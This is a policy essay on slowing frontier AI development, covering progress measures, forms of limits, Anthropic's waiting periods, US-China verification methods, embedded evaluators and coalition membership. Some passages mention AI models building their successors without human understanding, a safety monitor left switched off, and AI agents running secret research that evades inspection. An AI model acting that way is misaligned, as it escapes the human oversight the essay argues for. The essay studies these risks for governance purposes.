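| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| November 2027 | 272 hours | 86 hours |
| November 2028 | about 2,740 hours | 272 hours |

The limit would delay the 272-hour mark by a year and later marks by more. It would roughly restore the pace of 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled about every seven months, according to METR's January update to its method (METR 2026).

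The target would be hard to impose because a developer controls how many chips it uses and which experiments it runs, but learns a model's time horizon only by testing it. Nobody knows how much developers would have to cut compute to double the doubling time. If a new model overshoots the target, the company has already built it, so a rule would have to specify whether the company must lock the model away, delete it or just delay its successor.

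Time horizon measurements are also too uncertain for a strict limit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that allowing for error in the human times changes the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's estimate of 27 hours could therefore be anything from 12 to 62 hours. At the current rate of growth, that is an error of more than four months each way, so a rule about the growth rate would be easier to defend than one about the time horizon itself.

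Longer horizons will be harder to check. A 272-hour task would take one person nearly seven working weeks, and testers would have to pay several skilled people to attempt each one. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the other 26.

The same multiple also does not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose much more regularly with task length. This is reassuring for a rule that starts at 27 hours, provided the pattern also holds for tasks that take weeks.

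Success on tests may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80 per cent success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 per cent. Horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as the one Google measured on its own. A limit based on company work would be more realistic, but it would depend on figures supplied by the companies.

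#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one kind of task. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then raised the record from 169 to 174 in November. If the yearly gain were halved to about 7 points, the record would reach 181 a year later instead of 188, and would take two years to reach 188. The calculation is the same as for time horizons, except that the index grows by a number of points each year rather than by a multiple.

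Progress also arrives unevenly. Fable 5.2's five-point gain equaled about four months of progress at the old rate. Under a limit of seven points a year, that one release would have used more than eight months of the whole industry's allowance, and a rule would have to determine which company could use the allowance.

Governments would also have to agree on the normal pace before they could halve it. METR found that Anthropic's progress on this index had roughly doubled since October 2025. A single trend line across all companies can hide such a change. An Epoch AI analysis found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Another test, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although there was little early data for comparison. A limit based on programming tests could therefore restrict the skills most useful for AI research, while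 one based on a broad index might take effect too late.

### Five forms of limit

**A fixed cap** sets a level that nobody may exceed. It is simple, but better algorithms can make a cap on inputs meaningless, and a cap on capability eventually becomes a pause in progress. A cap can also apply to how companies use a model. One of Westover's suggestions is to ban the use of any model made after January 2026 for AI research. Companies could still sell newer models.

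A rising cap fits the idea of pacing best because it lets progress continue at a chosen speed. The cap's rate of increase has to account for better algorithms. If a cap on training compute doubles every year while better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as productive, the effective limit rises by a factor of 5.6 each year.

**A waiting period** delays the use of new models without limiting how much they improve on earlier ones. It doesn't require a measure of overall progress, but someone still has to decide which models are new enough to count. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows work immediately and the delay has more effect in the long run.

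**A trigger** takes effect only when tests find a dangerous capability, such as a model that can break into well-defended networks without help. This is closest to the July statement's request for an option to buy time. Testers may notice the capability too late, or people may disagree about whether a model has it.

Anthropic's safety policy already has a trigger based on pace. It applies when capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. A treaty with a trigger would need a neutral party to decide whether it had been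 met, since a company and an informed outsider can disagree even about a threshold the company wrote.

**A release condition tied to safety evidence** requires a company to prove that a model is safe enough before using or selling it, with an argument that engineers call a safety case. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their objections. The pace then depends on safety research, so companies that want to go faster have a reason to invest in it.

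Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy commercial pressure, and could approve dangerous models or favour some companies. Westover also argues that unsafe use is only one danger, because spies could steal a company's methods before it deploys anything. Rivals also can't easily believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now is a visible sacrifice.

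These are good reasons not to rely on safety cases alone, but safety cases may still be worth including because a cap on compute applies equally to careful and reckless companies. Leicht would use input limits, safety requirements and speed limits in sequence. Under such a scheme, a cap could give researchers time to work out what a convincing safety case looks like.

### Amodei's speed limit and Anthropic's own delays

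In his November essay, Dario Amodei proposes two of these forms. He calls the waiting period a speed limit. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces the passage.

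Amodei wants to draw a line within the broad range of ways AI can be used to develop AI. Companies have for years used models for routine jobs, such as writing code that filters data. At the other extreme is what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should allow it. A waiting period gives people time to study each model before it helps build another, though it does not forbid full recursive self-improvement outright.

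Under his final principle, pacing the frontier, the government could block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability unless evidence showed that safety and security had improved to match. This covers more than the releases Westover criticises, and its security requirement partly addresses the danger of theft, but it still depends on someone knowing how much safety is enough.

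Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that safety and security work can go ahead. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could become longer over time.

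The company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better protection for its model weights (the trained parameters) and better alignment before training a stronger model. No incident prompted the delay. Parekh adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

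### How much time the delays would buy

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of these measures with a computer model of AI development. In the model, AI does a growing share of the research, which speeds up further progress. They simulated development with and without each measure and compared the dates at which AI reached certain milestones. The estimates are medians of wide distributions.

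| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days, until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |

The estimate for Anthropic's training delay is small because the delay postpones only one stage of the work. Researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models, so the next run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

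Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that does little to postpone dangerous AI. Anthropic delayed mainly to improve security and alignment, which the estimate does not measure. The delay may also make the company's safety promises more believable to rivals.

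The waiting period has a larger effect because it affects every later generation. Suppose AI improves at a rate proportional to the strength of the AI tools that researchers may use. If capability would double every *D* days without a wait, then with a wait of *w* days it would double every *N* days, where *N* = *D* × 2<sup>*w*/*N*</sup>. A 60-day wait would lengthen a doubling time of 202 days to 240, an increase of less than a fifth. If the loop had already cut the doubling time to 30 days, the same wait would double it to 60. Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen it only to about 39.

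This supports Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod", like those used to slow a nuclear reaction. The wait has little effect while progress is gradual and much more when the loop is running fast. But the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model. For this reason, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days and a 14-day wait by only 37. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's.

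For the longer wait, Lifland also makes two generous assumptions, that the rule starts in January 2027 and that it covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of small upgrades, unless the law counted their combined effect.

None of these waits would provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their 15 per cent cap would delay an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI research, by about a year if it began in January 2027. They are not very confident in the details, and the estimate favours their own group's proposal. But cutting research by three-quarters would plausibly achieve more than delaying the use of each new model by a few weeks.

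Other critics consider the measures far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After learning of the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Lifland is more positive about the wait, partly because it lets a company practise the technique, but wants AI companies to pause capabilities research as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

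Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the delays. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its own safety standard is still "woefully inadequate". He also criticises Amodei for asserting without argument that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

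The six-week delay is some evidence against the accusation that Anthropic always puts speed first, and Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it is to its own disadvantage. But a company that needs to stay near the front to influence its rivals can delay only briefly.

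## How compliance could be verified

A government that accepts a limit on AI development will want to verify that its rivals are keeping to the same limit. Verification between the United States and China has to work despite deep distrust and without giving either country the other's models.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that a country's declared use of large-scale compute follows the rules and that there is no undeclared use. To do this, they have to locate the chips, learn what they are used for, confirm it without exposing secrets, and search for hidden sites.

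Nobody can yet do all of this against a determined government. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. This estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small sites almost as efficiently as at one large site.

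| Task | Main methods | Usable in late 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the chips | Registries, sales records, inspections | Inspections and records of new sales | A full count of chips already sold |
| Learn what they do | Declarations, network taps, power meters, security features in chips, re-running of training | Declarations; small pilots of the devices | Proof that the devices work in a frontier data centre |
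| Protect secrets | Cryptographic commitments, confidential computing, a neutral data centre | Commitments; confidential computing on some leading chips | A data centre that both governments trust |
| Find hidden sites | Satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers, interviews, short-notice inspections | Intelligence and whistleblower schemes | A reliable way to find small clusters |

### Locating the chips

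Chips are easier to track than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Only a handful of companies, such as TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC, can make advanced chips, so a registry could start at their factories. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number, the buyer would report where it installed the chip, and every later sale or disposal would update the record. Inspectors would then visit some of the sites and count the chips.

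Some of this verification could be in place within about a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The paper describes checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, could carry out some checks itself and leave others to exporters or accredited auditors. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. But export controls apply to American technology abroad, and an agreement would also have to cover chips in American data centres and chips that China makes for itself.

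On-site inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines inspections with accounts of nuclear material, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. But inspections take a lot of labour and show only what is happening on the day of the visit.

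Most plans depend on inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include short-notice inspections, but only four include monitoring devices inside or outside the chips.

### Learning what the chips do

Counting chips is not enough to verify compliance, because the same chip can run a finished model or train a new one. The hardware company Amodo responded to the July statement with *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. According to the paper, a developer might have to prove, for example, that certain chips only run finished models, that training follows agreed code and data, and that the model a company uses for its own research passed certain tests. The last of these would suit a waiting period, because it could show that a company's research agents were still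 running the old model.

The developer would begin by declaring its jobs, and inspectors would test the declaration in several ways.

**Network taps** copy the data that chips exchange. Training a model splits the work among thousands of chips that constantly share results, so the traffic reveals something about the job. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Baker and colleagues list two open problems: building suitable taps, and proving from the traffic that a cluster ran only the job its owner declared.

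**Power meters** help inspectors check that the declared jobs account for all the computing. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, and its power use over 90 days suggests they ran at 40 per cent of that speed. They would have performed about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations (FLOP). If the declared jobs add up to only 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the owner has to explain the difference. But a 10 per cent error in the estimate would be 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, almost a third of the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Engineers still need better models of how much power a given job should use.

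Inspectors can also re-run randomly chosen parts of the training and compare the results with the developer's records. This is more likely to expose large deceptions than small ones. Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 segments and inspectors repeat 50 of them, using half a per cent of the original computation. If the developer misreported 5 per cent of the segments, the inspectors have a 92 per cent chance of repeating at least one of those. If it misreported 0.1 per cent, the chance is only about 5 per cent.

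Even when a developer reports a training run honestly, the run is hard to repeat exactly, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a method that compares gradients, the adjustments a model receives during training, and tolerates small numerical differences. One alternative is to force the chips to give identical results, but this can slow training. Another is cryptographic proof that a run followed the rules, which still takes too much computation for routine use on large models.

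**Security features inside the chips** could give the most precise record of what the chips did. Some leading chips already have useful ones, but adding new ones would take years. Harack and colleagues point out that chipmakers guard their designs closely, and that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Chinese and American inspectors would have little reason to trust monitors inside each other's chips.

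Devices outside the chips avoid much of this problem, because manufacturers could build them with older technology that both sides can examine. Harack and colleagues thought such devices might be ready after as little as several months of focused work. More than a year later, they are still at the pilot stage. Amodo is building a system that re-runs computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with network taps attached. A startup, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat these methods, controls the test plan, and publishes both failures and successes.

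Both companies build verification technology, so the attacking team's results will be better evidence than the companies' own optimism. The pilots are also very small. A rack usually holds a few dozen chips, while a frontier data centre can hold more than 100,000. Success on a rack would show that the principle works, but not that technicians could install, maintain and protect thousands of devices.

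No single method has to be perfect if several are combined. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. If three layers each miss 30 per cent of violations and their failures are unrelated, less than 3 per cent of violations will escape all three. The advantage shrinks if the failures have a common cause, such as a supplier that secretly works for the country under inspection.

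### Confirming compliance without exposing secrets

To check a training run thoroughly, an inspector would need the code, the data and the model. A company would almost certainly refuse to hand these to a rival government, and its own government would probably forbid it.

Harack and colleagues suggest a way round this that uses cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can work back from the string to the file, but if the owner later changes the file, it will no longer match. The check would go like this:

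1. While the data centre works, trusted hardware produces commitments for the code, the data and the resulting model. The inspectors receive only these strings.
2. The company later sends the files, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together.
3. Computers there recalculate the strings to confirm that these are the original files.
4. They run the agreed tests, such as repeating part of the training or measuring a dangerous capability.
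5. Only the results leave the building.

The inspecting country could keep its tests secret too, so that the company could not prepare a model to pass them. But the company would need proof that a secret test was not copying its model, so each side would need a way to check the other's software without seeing everything in it.

The commitments could come from the chips themselves or from hardware in the network. Some leading chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues want more research on whether this would withstand extremely sophisticated cyberattacks. For the network option, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data passing between a cluster and the outside world where the data centre connects to the internet. Inspectors would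 then need to guard that one connection rather than trust thousands of chips.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. The cryptography is mature enough to support this, but the neutral data centre is the larger obstacle. The United States and China, which have not yet publicly agreed on who answers an incident alert, would have to agree on where to build the centre, who guards it and what happens to its contents if one of them leaves.

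Verification equipment could also do harm by leaking secrets, holding back innovation or giving whoever controls it power over other people's computers. Baker and colleagues want to limit the equipment to large-scale computing and to require several parties to approve any use of a device that can shut chips down as well as monitor them.

### Finding undeclared sites

A large training run would be difficult to hide. About 30,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would need roughly 100 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the construction and the cooling equipment, and intelligence agencies can track purchases, hiring and electricity supply. Cold War arms control treaties explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other in such ways and forbade interference.

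Research is much easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret project would eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

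Interviews and whistleblowers may reveal violations that sensors miss. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier of AI, which makes it practical to interview many of them. Whistleblower programmes could start quickly. Scher's model is the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An international scheme could also offer asylum to informants and their families. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and reporting a secret state project is far riskier than reporting a fraudulent bank.

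The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. The host has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. A similar right in an AI agreement might deter cheating, but governments may be reluctant to use it.

Automated research would make compliance harder to verify. If AI agents do the work, fewer people know about a secret project and can report it or be interviewed. AI systems are also easy to copy. However, inspectors could monitor AI agents much more closely than would be acceptable with human researchers.

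### The limits of a clean inspection

Baker and colleagues distinguish compliance from safety. Inspectors may be able to prove that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of compute, but this does not prove that the model is harmless. If governments choose the wrong limit, the rule will not work even if inspectors can verify that everyone obeys it.

Ambiguous results would also be common. If inspectors ran a weekly check at each of 200 data centres and 1 per cent of the checks raised a false alarm, they would have about 100 false alarms a year to investigate. The parties would need a routine for asking questions before making accusations, because treating every alarm as a violation would wreck the agreement and ignoring alarms might let a real violation through. Protection against a country that openly breaks the rules would depend on penalties rather than verification.

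### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, contains the most detailed legal text that uses these methods. The MIRI researchers want a halt, potentially for decades, until superintelligence can be built safely. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it would let companies keep offering existing models.

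The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. They would be the only initial members of a council that would decide by consensus, and a technical body would run the inspections. The head of that body could tighten the rules immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The limits on training depend on the total number of operations. The last column shows how long 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities, would need to reach each limit.

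| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 18 days |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban | More than 5 years |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban | More than 6 months |

The times are based on chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. At that speed, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that can legally go unmonitored, perform 16 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup>, operations a second. A run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP therefore takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, where the ban begins, takes 100 times as long, or about five years. The chip rule thus supports the training rule by keeping legal unmonitored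 clusters too small to reach the ban threshold any sooner.

These limits are strict. The ban starts at a hundredth of Biden's reporting threshold, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the permitted training compute. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and better algorithms get more out of the same compute. They compare the limits to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other powers scrap warships they already had.

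Before a training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer would have to give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data. One American and one Chinese inspector would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The run could use only training techniques from an approved list, and the technical body could stop it if the model showed worrying abilities. Developers of self-driving cars, medical tools and other AI that the body considers safe could get exemptions.

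Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. To prevent owners from avoiding the rule by reporting one cluster as several smaller ones, chips would count as one group if they share a site, have fast connections between them or work on the same job.

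The draft also requires governments to track down chips sold before the agreement. Some other plans concentrate on new chips, which will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply, correctly, that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A hidden stock of 30,000 H100s could perform the same training run whether it was 10 per cent of the world's chips or 0.1 per cent.

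#### The ban on research

The most controversial part of the draft is a ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the safe size for an unmonitored cluster would fall from 16 H100s to about five after a year and to fewer than two after two years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

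In the later paper on research restrictions, Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban, including full-time auditors at AI companies, AI systems that search code for forbidden work and report only violations, and regular statements signed by at least five employees from different departments. Scher expects a criminal ban to cut work on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If AI agents can do the research, the estimate could easily be too optimistic, since the threat of prison does not deter them and a few people could direct many agents.

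#### A weakness in the inspection rules

The draft's article on governance requires the council to approve short-notice inspections and to act by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow a country to do this. Both countries would still have inspectors at monitored facilities and their own intelligence, but short-notice inspections are mainly useful for undeclared sites, where there are no inspectors.

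Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Under their plan, the United States would give up its lead and some beneficial uses of AI. The plan could also expose secrets and help authoritarian governments watch researchers. They concede that the political will does not exist and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

#### Why pacing needs different checks

A halt is harder to verify than pacing in some ways, because it requires governments to find small clusters and police research. A pacing agreement could ignore anything too small to advance the frontier. The possible 10 per cent error at the 100,000-chip data centre is about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is 31 times the MIRI ban's threshold. The same error would be much less serious under a pacing rule that allowed runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

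In other ways, pacing is harder to verify than a halt. Any very large training run violates a halt, so inspectors need little information about its purpose, but pacing allows large runs to continue, and inspectors must determine whether each is within the limit. A cap on capabilities research would require them to distinguish that research from safety work on the same chips. A waiting period would require them to know which model a company's AI agents are using. Network taps and power meters can help, but someone who understands the company's work would have to answer these questions.

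### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, the outside assessors in the first step of Amodei's September plan, could verify compliance from inside a company. Amodei called embedding them the key step for verifying any promise to pace. He cited bank supervisors as a precedent, and nuclear inspectors are another. Since 1978, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and like bank supervisors, they have legal authority.

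Anthropic began with two main partners, the consulting company Accenture and METR. It announced the Accenture agreement on 18 September, under which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts the expected investment at at least $1 billion from each company over five years. The METR arrangement followed on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools.

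An evaluator inside a company can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the staff. Power meters can show how much computing a company did, but not whether managers ignored a warning or how much of the research was done by AI alone. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, no device on OpenAI's chips would have revealed that the company had left a safety monitor switched off, but an evaluator could have asked whether the monitor was running.

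METR's access has already led to a finding that was awkward for Anthropic. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. It reached this view using a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data.

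#### Who controls what the evaluators publish

Anthropic has given up some of its control over METR's publications. Under the earlier terms, the company could veto publication, and the reviewers saw only its internal risk report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. Under the new terms, it has no veto over METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move in at Anthropic") (Boero, 2026). It can still redact sensitive information, but METR can disclose that material was removed and whether it mattered.

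Anthropic's redactions to the November assessment of research acceleration show how much a right to redact can conceal. In a pacing effort, keeping faster research methods from competitors is a fair reason to redact. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. An official body with access to the unredacted report could check that judgement without publishing the report.

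Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification is premature because companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too. This is a strong objection to verifying that a company is "safe", but it applies less to a numerical pacing rule. An evaluator can check whether a company waited 60 days before using a new model even if nobody agrees on how dangerous the model is.

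#### Independence, money and security

Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR falls short of real independence in other ways. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standards for accountants, who cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

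The mid-July finding shows that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic, but it does not remove METR's conflict of interest. Accenture has a different one, because it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic itself says there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. If developers paid a levy to a public body that chose the evaluators, the evaluators would be less dependent on the companies they assess.

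Evaluators with access to a company's secrets are also targets for spies. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available AI models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. It did this before its staff moved into Anthropic, where the secrets are more valuable.

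The arrangement depends on Anthropic's consent, which is its greatest weakness. No law requires Anthropic to let METR stay, and METR cannot order the company to stop a training run. A law that made evaluators compulsory, as Amodei proposes, would solve the problem within the United States. China's government would still have little reason to rely on an American non-profit's word about an American company. An international agreement would need evaluators from both countries, as in the MIRI draft, or from a body that both governments trust.

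### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees who can speak to them freely. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

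The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the investigation's evidence. An AI company has a legitimate reason to control sensitive information, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while trying to help an evaluator. But whichever account is right, colleagues who saw three safety researchers lose their jobs may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible, and evaluators would have difficulty noticing what was left out.

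OpenAI signed its agreements with METR and three other evaluators five weeks later. Access to offices and computers will be much less useful if employees don't know what they may disclose. Each agreement should therefore state what employees can tell the evaluators without asking permission, and protect employees from punishment for doing so. Employees who are unsure whether they may disclose something should be able to ask someone other than the manager of the project under evaluation.

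## Which countries would have to join, and what would hold them to the terms

Inspectors can check only the countries that let them in, so the value of a pacing agreement depends heavily on who signs it. The tools the July signatories asked for require fewer partners than a limit would, and the United States could start building them while the membership of any later agreement is still undecided.

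### The smallest coalition that could pace the frontier

The United States and China could slow frontier AI development by themselves, at least for a while. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts American AI computing capacity in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China's at 231,000, and that of the other six G7 countries at 79,000 combined. That gave the United States about 75 per cent of the world total and China about 15 per cent. The UN's scientific panel has since reported the same shares. The counts are incomplete because companies do not announce every cluster, but the leading models also come from these two countries.

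The rest of the world has too little computing power to lead in AI, but enough that an agreement could not ignore it. If one developer could use all 79,000 of those chips, it could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about five weeks. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips, and any one of them could do the same run in a month or less. The newest American models probably took more computing than that, but more spending can close the gap.

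Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. Pacing would last longer than a halt because the leaders would keep advancing. If the leaders halved their speed and a developer two years behind kept its present speed, that developer would need four years to catch up, which is more time than Amodei hopes to gain.

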